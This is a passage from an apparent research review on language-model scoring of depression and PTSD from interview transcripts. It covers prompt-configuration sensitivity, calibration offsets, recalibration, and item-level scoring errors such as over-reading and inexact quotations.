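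*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* found that GPT's assessments of different disorders after a chat-based interview correlated with one another at 0.25 on average, compared with 0.43 for ordinary rating scales. The lower correlation could mean that the model distinguished better between disorders, but noisier assessments would also correlate less, so interpreting the figure also requires looking at accuracy for each disorder.

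### Links with later care costs

Kaliosis and colleagues also compared GPT-5's scores with what participants' mental health care had cost by their next visit, about a year later. The correlation was 0.268. The highest-scoring group accounted for about half of all the spending and the lowest for 12%. (The paper calls these groups quartiles but puts 20% of people in the top one.)

Much of this link overlaps with what the checklist already measures. After adjusting for people's own checklist scores, the correlation was 0.09 with later costs and 0.13 with their next checklist score. With so many participants, both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in costs.

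The link with costs at the time of the recording was stronger, at 0.28 after the same adjustment. People who are seeing a therapist may mention it when asked how they are, and GPT-5 could score them higher as a result. Cost is also an imperfect measure of need, because it leaves out people who are unwell but get no care.

Results from a trained program are some evidence that such links hold for new people. *Replicability and Validity of a New Artificial-Intelligence Assessment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes a program that researchers developed on 1,437 people and registered publicly before testing it on 346 others. Its scores correlated with the checklist at 0.38 and identified PTSD diagnoses with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for demographic details and trauma exposure. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about $700 more in mental health spending.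 Nobody has yet run this kind of test on a prompted model with its prompt fixed in advance.

### What a correlation of 0.45 allows

A correlation of 0.45 means that the model's scores account for about 20% of the variation in people's own scores (0.45² = 0.20). Suppose that checklist totals average 30 with a standard deviation of 12, and that the model scores someone one standard deviation above average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best estimate of that person's total is 30 + 0.45 × 12, or about 35. The 95% range is 21 points either way, from the bottom of the scale to 56, which is above every common cut-off. Without the model, the range would be 24 points either way, so the model's score narrows it by only about a tenth.

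The model is also weak at ranking people by their symptoms. In a pair of people, the one it scores higher has more symptoms roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Group averages are far more precise because individual errors cancel out. For 100 people whom the model scores at that level, the average total would fall within about 2 points of 35. A health programme could use such scores to compare clinics or look for change across a large population, if the model's offset is the same in each group. If people at one clinic speak more openly than people at another, the model could score the two groups differently even when their PTSD is equally severe.

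Scores estimated from recordings can also help decide whom to contact first when there is no questionnaire. But this checklist takes only a few minutes to complete, about as long as the recording, and gives the total far more accurately than an estimate from the recording does.

### Why PTSD may be harder to score than depression

One reason is avoidance, which is a symptom of PTSD. Someone who can't bear to think about an event is unlikely to describe it to a camera, so a transcript may contain less when avoidance is more severe. Direct questions don't fully solve the problem. In Tu and colleagues' interviews, the clinician asked about avoiding thoughts of the event, but GPT-4 still scored that symptom less accurately than any other. One participant said she avoided things by sitting, smoking and playing a video game, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary relaxation.

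PTSD severity is also difficult to score from a transcript because symptoms must be tied to a particular event. Poor sleep counts towards a PHQ-8 score whatever its cause, but in a CAPS-5 interview the clinician must assess every symptom in relation to one chosen trauma, according to *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale*. A transcript may show that someone sleeps badly without showing whether this began with the trauma, a divorce or a new baby.

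General conversation also offers less evidence. People asked how they are will often mention mood, tiredness or sleep, but few will bring up flashbacks or being easily startled. Accounts of the trauma don't necessarily help, because they describe what happened and may leave out how the person has been since. *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives of children* trained two language models on such accounts, and both predicted PTSD scores less accurately than guessing the average would. Other accounts contain more evidence. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a program trained on mothers' stories of childbirth that identified PTSD with an AUC of 0.80, much better than a model without such training.

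These reasons are plausible, but no study has shown that PTSD is harder to score when everything else is equal. In the DAIC interviews, Rosenman and colleagues' full method with GPT-3.5 had roughly half the squared error of guessing the average score, for both depression and PTSD. But scores on the two questionnaires are too closely correlated there to settle the question. The responders' recordings could provide a better test if the participants had also completed a depression questionnaire.

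## One set of interviews, 880 model configurations

Studies so far usually report results for a handful of prompts, although small additions to a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. When Kaliosis and colleagues added the typical distribution of people's scores to the prompt for Llama 3.1 70B, its average error fell by more than 4 points. A clinic setting up such a system would have to make many choices like this one without knowing their effects. In October 2026, Lin measured those effects by scoring the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews in 880 ways.

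Each of the 880 is a configuration, which combines one option from every row of this table:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 11 open models with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters |
| Instruction | complete the PHQ-8 for the participant; rate as an experienced psychiatrist; rate only what the participant explicitly reports; answer as the participant; use every cue, including tone and avoided topics |
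| Answer format | digits 0 to 3; letters with A for "not at all"; letters with A for "nearly every day"; a direct total from 0 to 24 |
| Transcript | the participant's words; the whole conversation |
| Scoring rule | the most likely answer; an average weighted by probability |

Lin registered the hypotheses and fixed the analysis code before comparing any scores with the participants' own PHQ-8 answers. Lin then ran the same procedure once on the 86 later interviews. Those transcripts contain only the participants' words, so only 440 of the 880 configurations could be used.

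### Reading scores from answer probabilities

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and for each piece it calculates a probability for every possible continuation. Lin didn't let the models write an answer. The prompt ended with the start of a reply, "Answer:", and Lin recorded how probable each permitted answer was as the next piece of text. Here are two invented examples for the woman who sleeps badly and never mentions food:

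| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Most likely answer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 | 2.10 |
| Appetite | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.10 |

The weighted average for sleep is 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.35 = 2.10. This average keeps information that a single digit loses, such as how close the model came to answering 3. Using probabilities also avoids the random variation from sampling answers, so when two configurations disagree, the cause is almost always a difference in their set-up.

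If a transcript holds no evidence and the model assigns equal probability to all four answers, the weighted average gives each item 1.5. Eight such items add up to 12, which is a positive screen. But this can't explain most of Lin's results, because switching from the weighted average to the most likely answer changed a median of only 4% of screening decisions.

A more serious drawback is that people don't normally use language models this way. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 2's most probable first piece of text didn't match the answer it then wrote. The paper also reports that written answers were generally more accurate on a multiple-choice test. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports the same mismatch on opinion survey questions. Starting the reply with "Answer:" should make such mismatches rarer, and nine of Lin's 11 models put at least 99% of their probability on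 the permitted answers. However, this opening also prevents a model from reasoning in writing before it answers.

### How much of a score comes from the model

Lin asked how much of the variation in scores comes from the people interviewed and how much from the way they were scored. In this invented example, two models score three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
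| Model X | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Model Y | 11 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

Both models give the same point differences between the three people. But most of the variation among the six scores comes from the models, whose averages are 8 points apart, while the people's averages span only 4. Someone who sees a score of 11 without knowing which model produced it learns little about the person.

Lin divided up the variation in the same way for the 330 configurations that produced item sums from weighted averages:

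| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5% |
| Person and model in combination | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The combination of model and answer format accounts for a large share because the same format raised some models' scores more than others'. The combination of person and model covers cases in which one model scored a particular person relatively high and another model didn't. All the components that involve the person add up to only 31%. In the 86 later interviews, the model accounted for 26.2% and stable differences between people for 13.0%.

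These percentages depend on which models are compared. The model's share would be smaller in a group of similar models and larger in a group with an outlier. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the model's share was always larger than the share for stable differences between people, but the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 6.3. The "about three times as much" figure is therefore specific to these 11 models.

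Averaging the scores from all 330 configurations removes much of what is specific to each one. These averages explained 53% of the variance in participants' own totals, a correlation of about 0.73, which is within the range for purpose-built interviews. The 10.5% therefore doesn't mean that the transcripts contain little information about depression.

### Similar rankings, different decisions

Many configurations ranked people well. The median AUC was 0.75, and 540 of the 880 reached at least 0.70. But models with similar AUCs flagged very different numbers of people at the PHQ-8 cut-off of 10. For comparison, 30% of participants screened positive by their own answers. The table shows six of the 11 models, with medians across each model's 80 configurations.

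| Model | AUC | Share flagged (range) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.85 | 33% (1–82%) | 71% | 83% | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 24% (0–68%) | 54% | 89% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 67% (17–98%) | 93% | 45% | +5.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.81 | 14% (0–46%) | 31% | 95% | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 85% (21–100%) | 98% | 21% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 99% (0–100%) | 100% | 2% | +7.3 |

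Mistral and gpt-oss rank people almost equally well, but Mistral typically flags nearly everyone, while gpt-oss misses about two thirds of the people who screen positive.

Lin illustrates the problem with one configuration each of Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, whose AUCs were 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would screen positive on the questionnaire, and the two configurations would sort them like this:

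| | Flagged | Positive people found | Positive people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 29 | 1 | 51 |

This is an extreme case, because Lin took the configuration with the median AUC from each model and picked the pair with the widest gap in the number flagged. The Qwen configuration was also much stricter than most of that model's others. A more typical difference is 28 percentage points, the median gap in the share flagged across all pairs of configurations with AUCs of at least 0.70 and within 0.02 of each other.

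The offset accounts for nearly all of these differences. Lin fitted a curve that predicts the share flagged from the offset alone:

share flagged = Φ((offset − c) / s)

Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point, c is the offset at which a configuration flags half of the people, and s sets how steep the curve is. The fitted curve explained 91% of the variation between configurations, and 90% in the later interviews without refitting. Near the middle, each extra point of offset raises the number of people flagged by 13 per 100, which makes s about 3.1. A configuration with an offset 3 points above c would therefore flag about 84% of people.

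Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since both quantities come from the same scores and higher scores exceed a fixed cut-off more often. Knowing that so little else matters at the cut-off is still useful, because many studies report AUC, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score.

It matters to a patient whether another reasonable configuration would have made a different decision. If a share f of configurations flags someone, the chance that two randomly chosen ones disagree about that person is very close to 2 × f × (1 − f), which peaks at 50% when the configurations split evenly. Among the 540 configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, the average chance of disagreement was 40%. Half of all 880 configurations flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 total was 5, well below the cut-off. People who reported few or no symptoms (4 points or less) were flagged by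 35% of the configurations with good AUCs.

Stricter selection reduced disagreement a lot, to 12% among the 75 configurations whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. But selecting those 75 required everyone's questionnaire answers, which a clinic wouldn't have.

### Small changes to the request

To isolate the effect of each choice, Lin compared pairs of configurations that differed only in that choice. The first column of figures shows how many people got a different decision at the cut-off of 10. For the second column, each configuration flagged its highest-scoring people, up to the number who screened positive on the questionnaire, so a constant offset in its scores made no difference.

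| Change | Decisions changed at 10 | Decisions changed with equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| Direct total instead of item sum | 24% | 15% |
| Score only explicit reports, and undiscussed symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Reverse the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
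| Answer as the participant | 8% | 11% |
| Use tone and other cues | 8% | 11% |
| Rate as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |

Telling the model it is an experienced psychiatrist, a common piece of prompting advice, made the least difference of any change in the table.

The most troubling result came from reversing the answer letters, a change with no clinical meaning. In one version A stands for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day", and the other reverses the order. The reversal changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by 85 points for one of them.

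A preference for certain letters could produce this. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on every item, regardless of the transcript. With A as "not at all", each item scores 1.0 and the total is 8. With the letters reversed, each item scores 2.0 and the total is 16. The preference could also be for the option listed first, since Lin's reversed version changed the order of the options too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that models scoring texts against a list of score descriptions favour particular positions in the list, and that averaging over a few random orders reduces the error for most models.

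Letters are best avoided with Lin's models. Item sums had a median AUC of 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters. Direct totals, which Lin requested only in digits, also had a median AUC of 0.78, but people's scores were higher with item sums in 8 of the 11 models.

The instruction to score undiscussed symptoms as absent lowered the median share flagged by 27 percentage points. A drop was expected, because scoring missing items this way can only reduce totals. The instruction also limited the model to explicit reports and prohibited speculation, so the result doesn't show how much each part contributed.

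Decisions can change even after a clinic has settled on its prompt. When Lin reran Qwen 2.5 7B as a compressed file on different software, a median of 21% of decisions changed. The comparison can't separate the effects of the compression and the software, but a supplier could change either without telling the clinic. Replacing hand-made transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of decisions, and as many as 37% for some configurations.

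The effect of transcription errors seems to depend on the model. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three small models estimate scores on an anxiety and depression questionnaire from short recordings of 111 people in Scotland. They ran each model three times on every transcript. When about one word in ten was wrong, the agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's depression scores across runs fell from an intraclass correlation of 0.82 to 0.38. Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B stayed at about 0.9 or higher.

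### What else the scores followed

Only 4% of Lin's configurations correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with the PTSD checklist. The two questionnaires are so closely related in these interviews that even a perfect depression score might not separate them clearly. The results for people below the depression cut-off are more revealing. Among those with the same PHQ-8 total, people with more PTSD symptoms were more likely to screen positive (partial correlation 0.36, and 0.23 in the later interviews).

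People who talked more also got more positive screens than their PHQ-8 totals would predict, with partial correlations of 0.25 and 0.26. Longer transcripts contain more remarks that a model could count as symptoms, but some people may also have disclosed more in the interview than on the form. Lin's data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Comparisons between groups were also unreliable. On the questionnaires, women reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Men had the higher average in 16% of configurations, and the difference between men and women was statistically significant in 14%.

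Lin also gave the models only Ellie's side of the conversation. The median model still reached an AUC of 0.59, a little better than guessing. Lin had predicted a figure above 0.60. The first analysis gave 0.61, but it had left out one model without warning because of a faulty output. Correcting the fault lowered the figure to 0.59, so the prediction failed.

Ellie's questions depend on earlier answers, so her words contain information about the person she is interviewing. Burdisso and colleagues (2024) first reported in *DAIC-WOZ* that programs can exploit this. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to a few prompts, such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" Ellie asks further questions about therapy if the person says yes, and different ones if not.

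Programs trained on these interviews can learn such patterns thoroughly. On the DAIC-WOZ development interviews, one of Watawana and colleagues' programs had an F1 of 0.88 using the interviewer's words and 0.85 using the participants' words. On the test interviews, these fell to 0.62 and 0.59, and a second program did worse with the interviewer's words than with the participants'. Lin's models had no such training, which may be why they gained so little from Ellie's questions. Including the whole conversation still changed 17% of decisions when equal numbers were flagged.

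### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Researchers often check a questionnaire by asking whether its items agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for eight items is:

α = 8/7 × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies far more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. Lin's configurations had a median alpha of 0.91, which would normally count as excellent.

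However, alpha was unrelated to accuracy across configurations. Its correlation with AUC was 0.02, and −0.06 in the later interviews. A configuration that scored people only on how much they talk, and gave each person the same number on all eight items, would have an alpha of exactly 1. When people fill in a questionnaire themselves, a high alpha suggests that their eight separate answers reflect a common problem, but a model can base all eight scores on a single general impression, which may be wrong.

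Rewording the request is a better check, because configurations whose scores stayed similar under the other four instructions tended to have higher AUCs (a correlation of 0.71). Lin then used this stability to choose a configuration for each model without any questionnaire answers. In the later interviews, the chosen configuration beat the model's median in 9 of 11 cases, as Lin had predicted, but it beat a plain default, with the questionnaire's own wording and digit answers, in only 5 of 11. Most of its apparent success came from avoiding letter answers. Large changes after rewording are therefore a good reason to distrust a configuration, but stability doesn't identify the best one.

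Agreement between repeated runs has similar limits. In Lin's study, it tracked AUC fairly well. Among the three models Loweimi and colleagues tested, Gemma had the most consistent scores, with intraclass correlations of about 0.95, but its depression scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with participants' own scores. Phi-4 was slightly less consistent but more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.56.

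### How many people and which people

Two configurations can disagree because one flags more people than the other, or because they pick different people. Lin separates these with an identity that holds for any pair:

disagreement = difference in share flagged + 2 × smaller one-sided disagreement

One-sided disagreement is the share of people whom one configuration flags and the other doesn't. Suppose one configuration flags 24 people out of 100 and another flags 80. If all 24 are among the 80, the two disagree about 56 people, the fewest possible with those totals. Each of the 24 who is not among the 80 adds two disagreements, so if there are 2 such people, the configurations disagree about 60.

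Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement came from some configurations flagging more people than others. The lenient configurations flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

The configurations differ on who is most depressed, even when they all flag the same number of people. When each flagged its 57 highest-scoring participants, the same number as screened positive on the questionnaire, two configurations differed on about 18% of people, or about 34 of the 189. On average, 40 of the 57 people flagged by one were also flagged by the other. Shorter lists overlapped even less, and when each configuration flagged only its top tenth, nearly half the names differed.

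Flagging equal numbers also changes which participants the disagreement is about. At the cut-off of 10, nearly half of it concerned participants who reported few or no symptoms. With equal numbers flagged, the chance of disagreement was 9% for these participants, compared with 27% for those who scored 10 to 14.

Lin's broad grid makes the first kind of disagreement look larger than it would be in practice. A quarter of the 880 configurations used reversed letters, which a clinic would have no reason to choose. Lin therefore repeated the analysis with narrower sets of configurations. One of these, the "sensible" set, uses only the questionnaire's own instruction or the psychiatrist version, with digits, item sums and weighted averages.

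| Configurations compared | Number | Disagreement at 10 | Disagreement with equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% | 27% |
| AUC of at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% | 18% |
| Sensible choices only | 44 | 31% | 21% |
| One standard configuration per model | 11 | 32% | 25% |

The last column includes only configurations that use weighted averages. Removing the odd choices reduced disagreement at the cut-off from 44% to 31%, which is still high. When configurations flagged the same number of people, they still disagreed about roughly one person in five, so strange prompts are not the main reason configurations choose different people.

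### Recalibration with 40 people

If offsets cause most of the disagreement, a clinic could ask some of its own patients to fill in the PHQ-8 and use their answers to adjust the cut-off. Lin tested this by randomly choosing 40 participants, using their questionnaires to reset each configuration's cut-off, and checking the decisions on everyone else. Lin repeated the test on 200 random splits and included only configurations whose AUC among the 40 was at least 0.70.

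One rule is to choose the cutoff that flags as many people as the questionnaire does. Suppose that 12 of the 40 people screen positive on the questionnaire, but a configuration gives 32 of the 40 a score of 10 or more. The clinic finds that the configuration's twelfth-highest score is 15.2, and from then on it flags anyone who scores at least 15.2.

Lin compared this rule with four others:

| How the cut-off was set | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
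|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cut-off of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Match the number flagged | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Subtract the offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% | 89% |
| Keep at least 80% of positive cases | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

(Sensitivity and specificity are medians across configurations, while the other figures are averages.)

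Recalibrating to match the number flagged halved disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. Results were almost the same in the later interviews, with 21% disagreement and 75% accuracy. The improvement is large for 40 questionnaires, but labeling everyone negative would be 70% accurate. After recalibration, kappa with the participants' own screening results works out to roughly 0.4.

The rules with the lowest disagreement between configurations also missed the most people. Two configurations can agree more often simply because both flag hardly anyone. Among 100 people, 30 of whom are positive on the questionnaire, linear regression would miss about 17 and raise 6 false alarms. Matching the number flagged would miss 13 and raise 11 false alarms. The rule that keeps at least 80% of positive cases would miss only 7 but raise 22 false alarms. Which rule is best depends on how many missed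 cases a clinic will accept.

Recalibration, like predictive redistribution, leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a configuration still ranks the same people highest. About 20% disagreement remains, which is close to the figure when configurations flag equal numbers of people. Collecting 80 questionnaires instead of 40 didn't reduce this disagreement.

The adjustments also didn't always work on new interviews. When Lin subtracted the original offsets from scores in the 86 later interviews, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% of the interviewees screened positive. Cut-offs chosen to match the number flagged came closer, flagging 37%.

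Taking a majority vote of the recalibrated configurations raised accuracy further, to 78%. Among people on whom at least 80% of configurations agreed, accuracy was 86%. Lockfisch and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical models and likewise found that combining models and abstaining improved accuracy. In Lin's study, however, the 80% threshold excluded 21 of the 45 people who screened positive and only 22 of the 104 who didn't, so nearly half of the people the screening was meant to find would still need to be assessed another way.

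The model is little help to a clinic that only wants to know how common depression is among its patients. The 40 questionnaires alone gave a 95% interval about 25 percentage points wide, and adding the model's scores for everyone else gave one about 27 points wide.

Lin added the recalibration and equal-number analyses after seeing the results from the later interviews, so these analyses are exploratory even where both sets of interviews agree. Both sets also come from the same laboratory. The main findings have stronger support, since five of the seven registered predictions held in the first set and five of the six that could be tested held in the second.

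### Would newer models disagree as much?

Lin's largest model has 21 billion parameters. The licences for the interviews required local processing, and Lin used models already on the workstation. Two of the 11 models were designed to reason before answering, but one had to leave its reasoning blank and the other ran at its lowest reasoning setting. No published reply to the study or repeat of it on frontier models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

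Among the models Lin tested, larger ones ranked people better and their configurations agreed more with each other. But even for the largest, the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points depending on the configuration. The evidence on stronger models comes from other tasks.

Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether language models rate the severity of depression in Reddit posts differently when they write out their reasoning first. The test used 706 posts from each of two collections that annotators had labelled for severity. When asked for a label directly, three models rated 47 to 77% of posts as more severe than the annotators had. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash overrated only 18 to 24% of posts in one collection and 54% in the other when they reasoned first. A model with 9 billion parameters improved very little or got worse.

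Reasoning also made the stronger models miss more of the severe cases. In the first collection, DeepSeek underrated 16 of the 56 severe posts when it answered directly and 42 when it reasoned first. For Claude, the number rose from 33 to 41. Raising a cut-off involves a similar trade-off, but that does not fully explain DeepSeek's improvement in this collection. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, rose from 0.22 to 0.50 with reasoning, but only to 0.33 when its direct answers were recalibrated with 600 labelled posts. In the other collection, recalibration did about as well as reasoning. Lin's results may therefore exaggerate the offsets of models that can reason, though short posts differ from interviews as evidence.

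*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much like Lin's reversed letters. Seven models graded texts on a scale where 5 meant excellent, and again on one where 1 did. The models also repeated the grading on the normal scale, to show how often their grades changed without a reversal. For summaries of news articles, GPT-4o mini gave the same grade 90% of the time on a repeat but only 65% after the reversal. The newer GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the reversal, at 86% and 82%. On a ten-point scale for chatbot replies, its agreement fell further, from 74% to 59%.

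Rewording also seems to matter less for the strongest models. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports agreement between answers to differently worded prompts about medical images, with kappas of 0.95 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro. Other models' answers varied much more. In the acted psychiatric interviews that Lenz and colleagues used, adding symptom definitions to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 70% to 72%. It raised GPT-OSS 20B's from 40% to 54% and lowered Qwen 3 Next's from 66% to 53%.

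The choice of model still matters. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) compared five models on the same clinical interviews, and their accuracy in diagnosing depression ranged from 77% for GPT-4o mini to 86% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 mini, the newest of the three OpenAI models, reached 85%. Those gaps are modest, but models with similar accuracy can still disagree about many individuals, as Lin's results show.

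The self-reported criterion limits Lin's accuracy figures but not the disagreement between configurations, which can be counted without any criterion.

A larger gap is that no clinicians read the same transcripts, so nobody knows whether 31 or 40% disagreement is worse than clinicians would do. Lenz and colleagues found that pairs of mostly early-career clinicians disagreed on 35% of ratings. The similarity to Lin's figures is probably a coincidence, because those clinicians watched acted interviews and chose between three answers for each symptom, whereas Lin's configurations made one yes-or-no decision per person. A fair comparison would need several clinicians to read the DAIC transcripts and decide independently whether each participant would score 10 or more.

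## Errors the studies share, and results on which they differ

*New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being* (Tang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Missouri, describes Psycho Analyst, a custom version of ChatGPT for mental health screening. It includes an abridged record of Psycho Analyst scoring a participant from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The record shows how a model gets from someone's words to a score, which average errors don't show.

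### One transcript, item by item

Psycho Analyst first gave a PHQ-8 total of 13. When Tang asked it to explain the score for each symptom, the total dropped to 10, exactly at the cut-off. These are the second set of scores:

| Symptom | What the model cited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | finds it hard to relax, pursues old outlets less | 2 |
| Low mood | "I'm depressed about it", "I've kind of lost myself" | 3 |
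| Sleep | has no problem "when I get a chance to fall asleep" | 0 |
| Tiredness | has lost motivation, isn't making much progress | 2 |
| Appetite | nothing printed | 0 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | has little pride, has lost motivation, "I'm depressed about it" | 2 |
| Concentration | "I don't seem to be able to help myself" | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | nothing printed | 0 |
| Total | | 10 |

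The point for concentration has the weakest support. The first version of the output includes more of the remark, in which the person says they used to help people and now can't seem to help themselves. That may express a sense of failure, but it has little to do with trouble concentrating on a newspaper or television, the PHQ-8's examples. Without this point, the total is 9 and the person screens negative.

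The tiredness score is also doubtful, because lost motivation fits the loss-of-interest item better and none of the printed remarks mentions tiredness or low energy.

Every score above zero depends on how often the symptom occurs. Psycho Analyst scored low mood as "nearly every day" and three other symptoms as "more than half the days", but the person never says how often any of them occurs. The only frequency the person mentions, "every once in a while", refers to feeling inspired. If the model had scored all five symptoms as "several days", the total would have been 5, the same as the participant's own total. This could be a coincidence, since the dissertation doesn't give the participant's answers to each item.

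One score may be too low, because the remark about sleep could mean either that the person sleeps well or that something often keeps them awake. A human interviewer would probably have asked which they meant.

The drop from 13 to 10 came from sleep, appetite and movement, which each went from 1 to 0. The printed output contains no evidence for any of those three points.

People can understate their symptoms on a form, so someone who says "kind of lost myself" may be more depressed than a total of 5 indicates. However, the quoted words don't support a total of 10.

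### How models read in more than was said

Over-reading means giving a symptom a higher score than the transcript supports. One form is assuming a frequency that the person never gave, since in ordinary conversation people say they feel low without saying on how many days. Hu and colleagues' interviewing system made a similar mistake when it scored an "occasional" loss of interest as 3 because the effect on the person's life was large. Such inferences may also partly explain why Lin's models flagged far fewer people when told to score only explicit reports.

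A model can also count one remark under several items. This is sometimes reasonable, since someone who lies awake until three and then drags herself to work has described both poor sleep and tiredness. But in Tang's example, "I'm depressed about it" counts towards both low mood and feeling bad about oneself. The remark about lost motivation supports loss of interest in the first version and feeling bad about oneself in the second. A person with one serious complaint can score points on several symptoms this way. Kebe and colleagues limited the problem by giving the model only the part of the interview about the symptom it was scoring.

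Models can count past problems as current symptoms. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), Li and colleagues' models made this mistake with students who talked about recovering from a bad period, even though the models' instructions were to use only evidence from the previous two weeks. In another of Tang's examples, Psycho Analyst rated the likelihood of an ongoing disorder at 5 out of 7 for a participant with a history of depression whose wife had recently left. It also cited changeable mood, so the rating was not based on history alone. Wu and colleagues considered the same risk when they gave EmoTrack an optional memory of a client's previous counselling session. The program learns how much weight to give that memory, because earlier disclosures can mislead once symptoms have changed.

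The concentration score is an example of a model scoring general distress as a specific symptom. A general impression of distress could also explain why PTSD symptoms raised depression scores in Lin's study, and why GPT-4 Turbo produced useful total scores from the wrong symptoms in Li and colleagues' life-history interviews, though neither result proves it.

### Why quotations don't prevent over-reading

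One proposed safeguard is to make the model cite the transcript. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that explanations written after a decision are prone to invention. Their system, RED, finds relevant passages for each PHQ-8 symptom first and bases its decision on them. On the DAIC-WOZ development interviews, RED had an average F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for prompting GPT-4o directly. (RED decides only whether someone is depressed and doesn't score the symptoms.)

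Zhang and colleagues describe retrieved evidence as free from hallucination because it comes straight from the interview. Retrieval protects against invented quotations, but the model can still misinterpret what was said. The search ranks passages by their similarity to a question about the symptom, so it can return a passage even when nobody mentioned the symptom. Another part of the system judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and it can also be wrong.

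Quotations generated by a model need checking too. In the first version of Tang's example, the person says, "I've lost quite a bit of that... whatever." In the second, the sentence ends with "motivation". At least one of these isn't an exact quotation, and the extra word makes the remark look relevant to low energy.

A correct score can also lack support. If the person in Tang's example did have trouble concentrating on several days, a score of 1 would match the questionnaire, but the cited remark still wouldn't show that trouble. Ordinary accuracy figures would count the score as correct. *EviDial* (2026) tests whether a dialogue contains enough evidence to justify a symptom label, even when the model's prediction matches the label.

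### Scores that are too low

Models can also miss symptoms, especially in people who say little. In Lin's study, participants who talked more screened positive more often than their questionnaires predicted, so quieter participants did so less often.

The clearest evidence of under-scoring comes from a different group of patients, people at risk of schizophrenia. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) tested a model on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which covers 24 symptoms. With transcripts of open interviews, the model's scores for five symptoms, including depression, anxiety and guilt, did not meet the study's accuracy threshold, and all five were too low. With transcripts from PSYCHS, an interview designed to assess psychosis risk, scores for only three symptoms did not meet the threshold. Depression and anxiety scores were again too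 low, while the score for disorganised thinking was too high.

The model scored symptoms that patients report themselves more accurately from PSYCHS interviews. The type of interview made no clear difference for symptoms that an interviewer observes. This fits the idea that models underestimate symptoms that the interviewer doesn't ask about, though results from people at risk of psychosis may not apply to depression screening.

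The studies provide less direct evidence about people who play down their symptoms. A clinician may notice that someone who claims to be fine looks exhausted, but a transcript contains only the claim. Reducing over-reading can also worsen under-scoring, as it did for the stronger models in Chen's test with Reddit posts.

### Learning from the interviewer's questions

A program can also reach the right answer without using anything the participant said. Burdisso and colleagues showed this in *DAIC-WOZ* by training two kinds of program to identify depressed participants: Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a network that links interviews to the words in them. They trained one version of each on participants' words and another on Ellie's.

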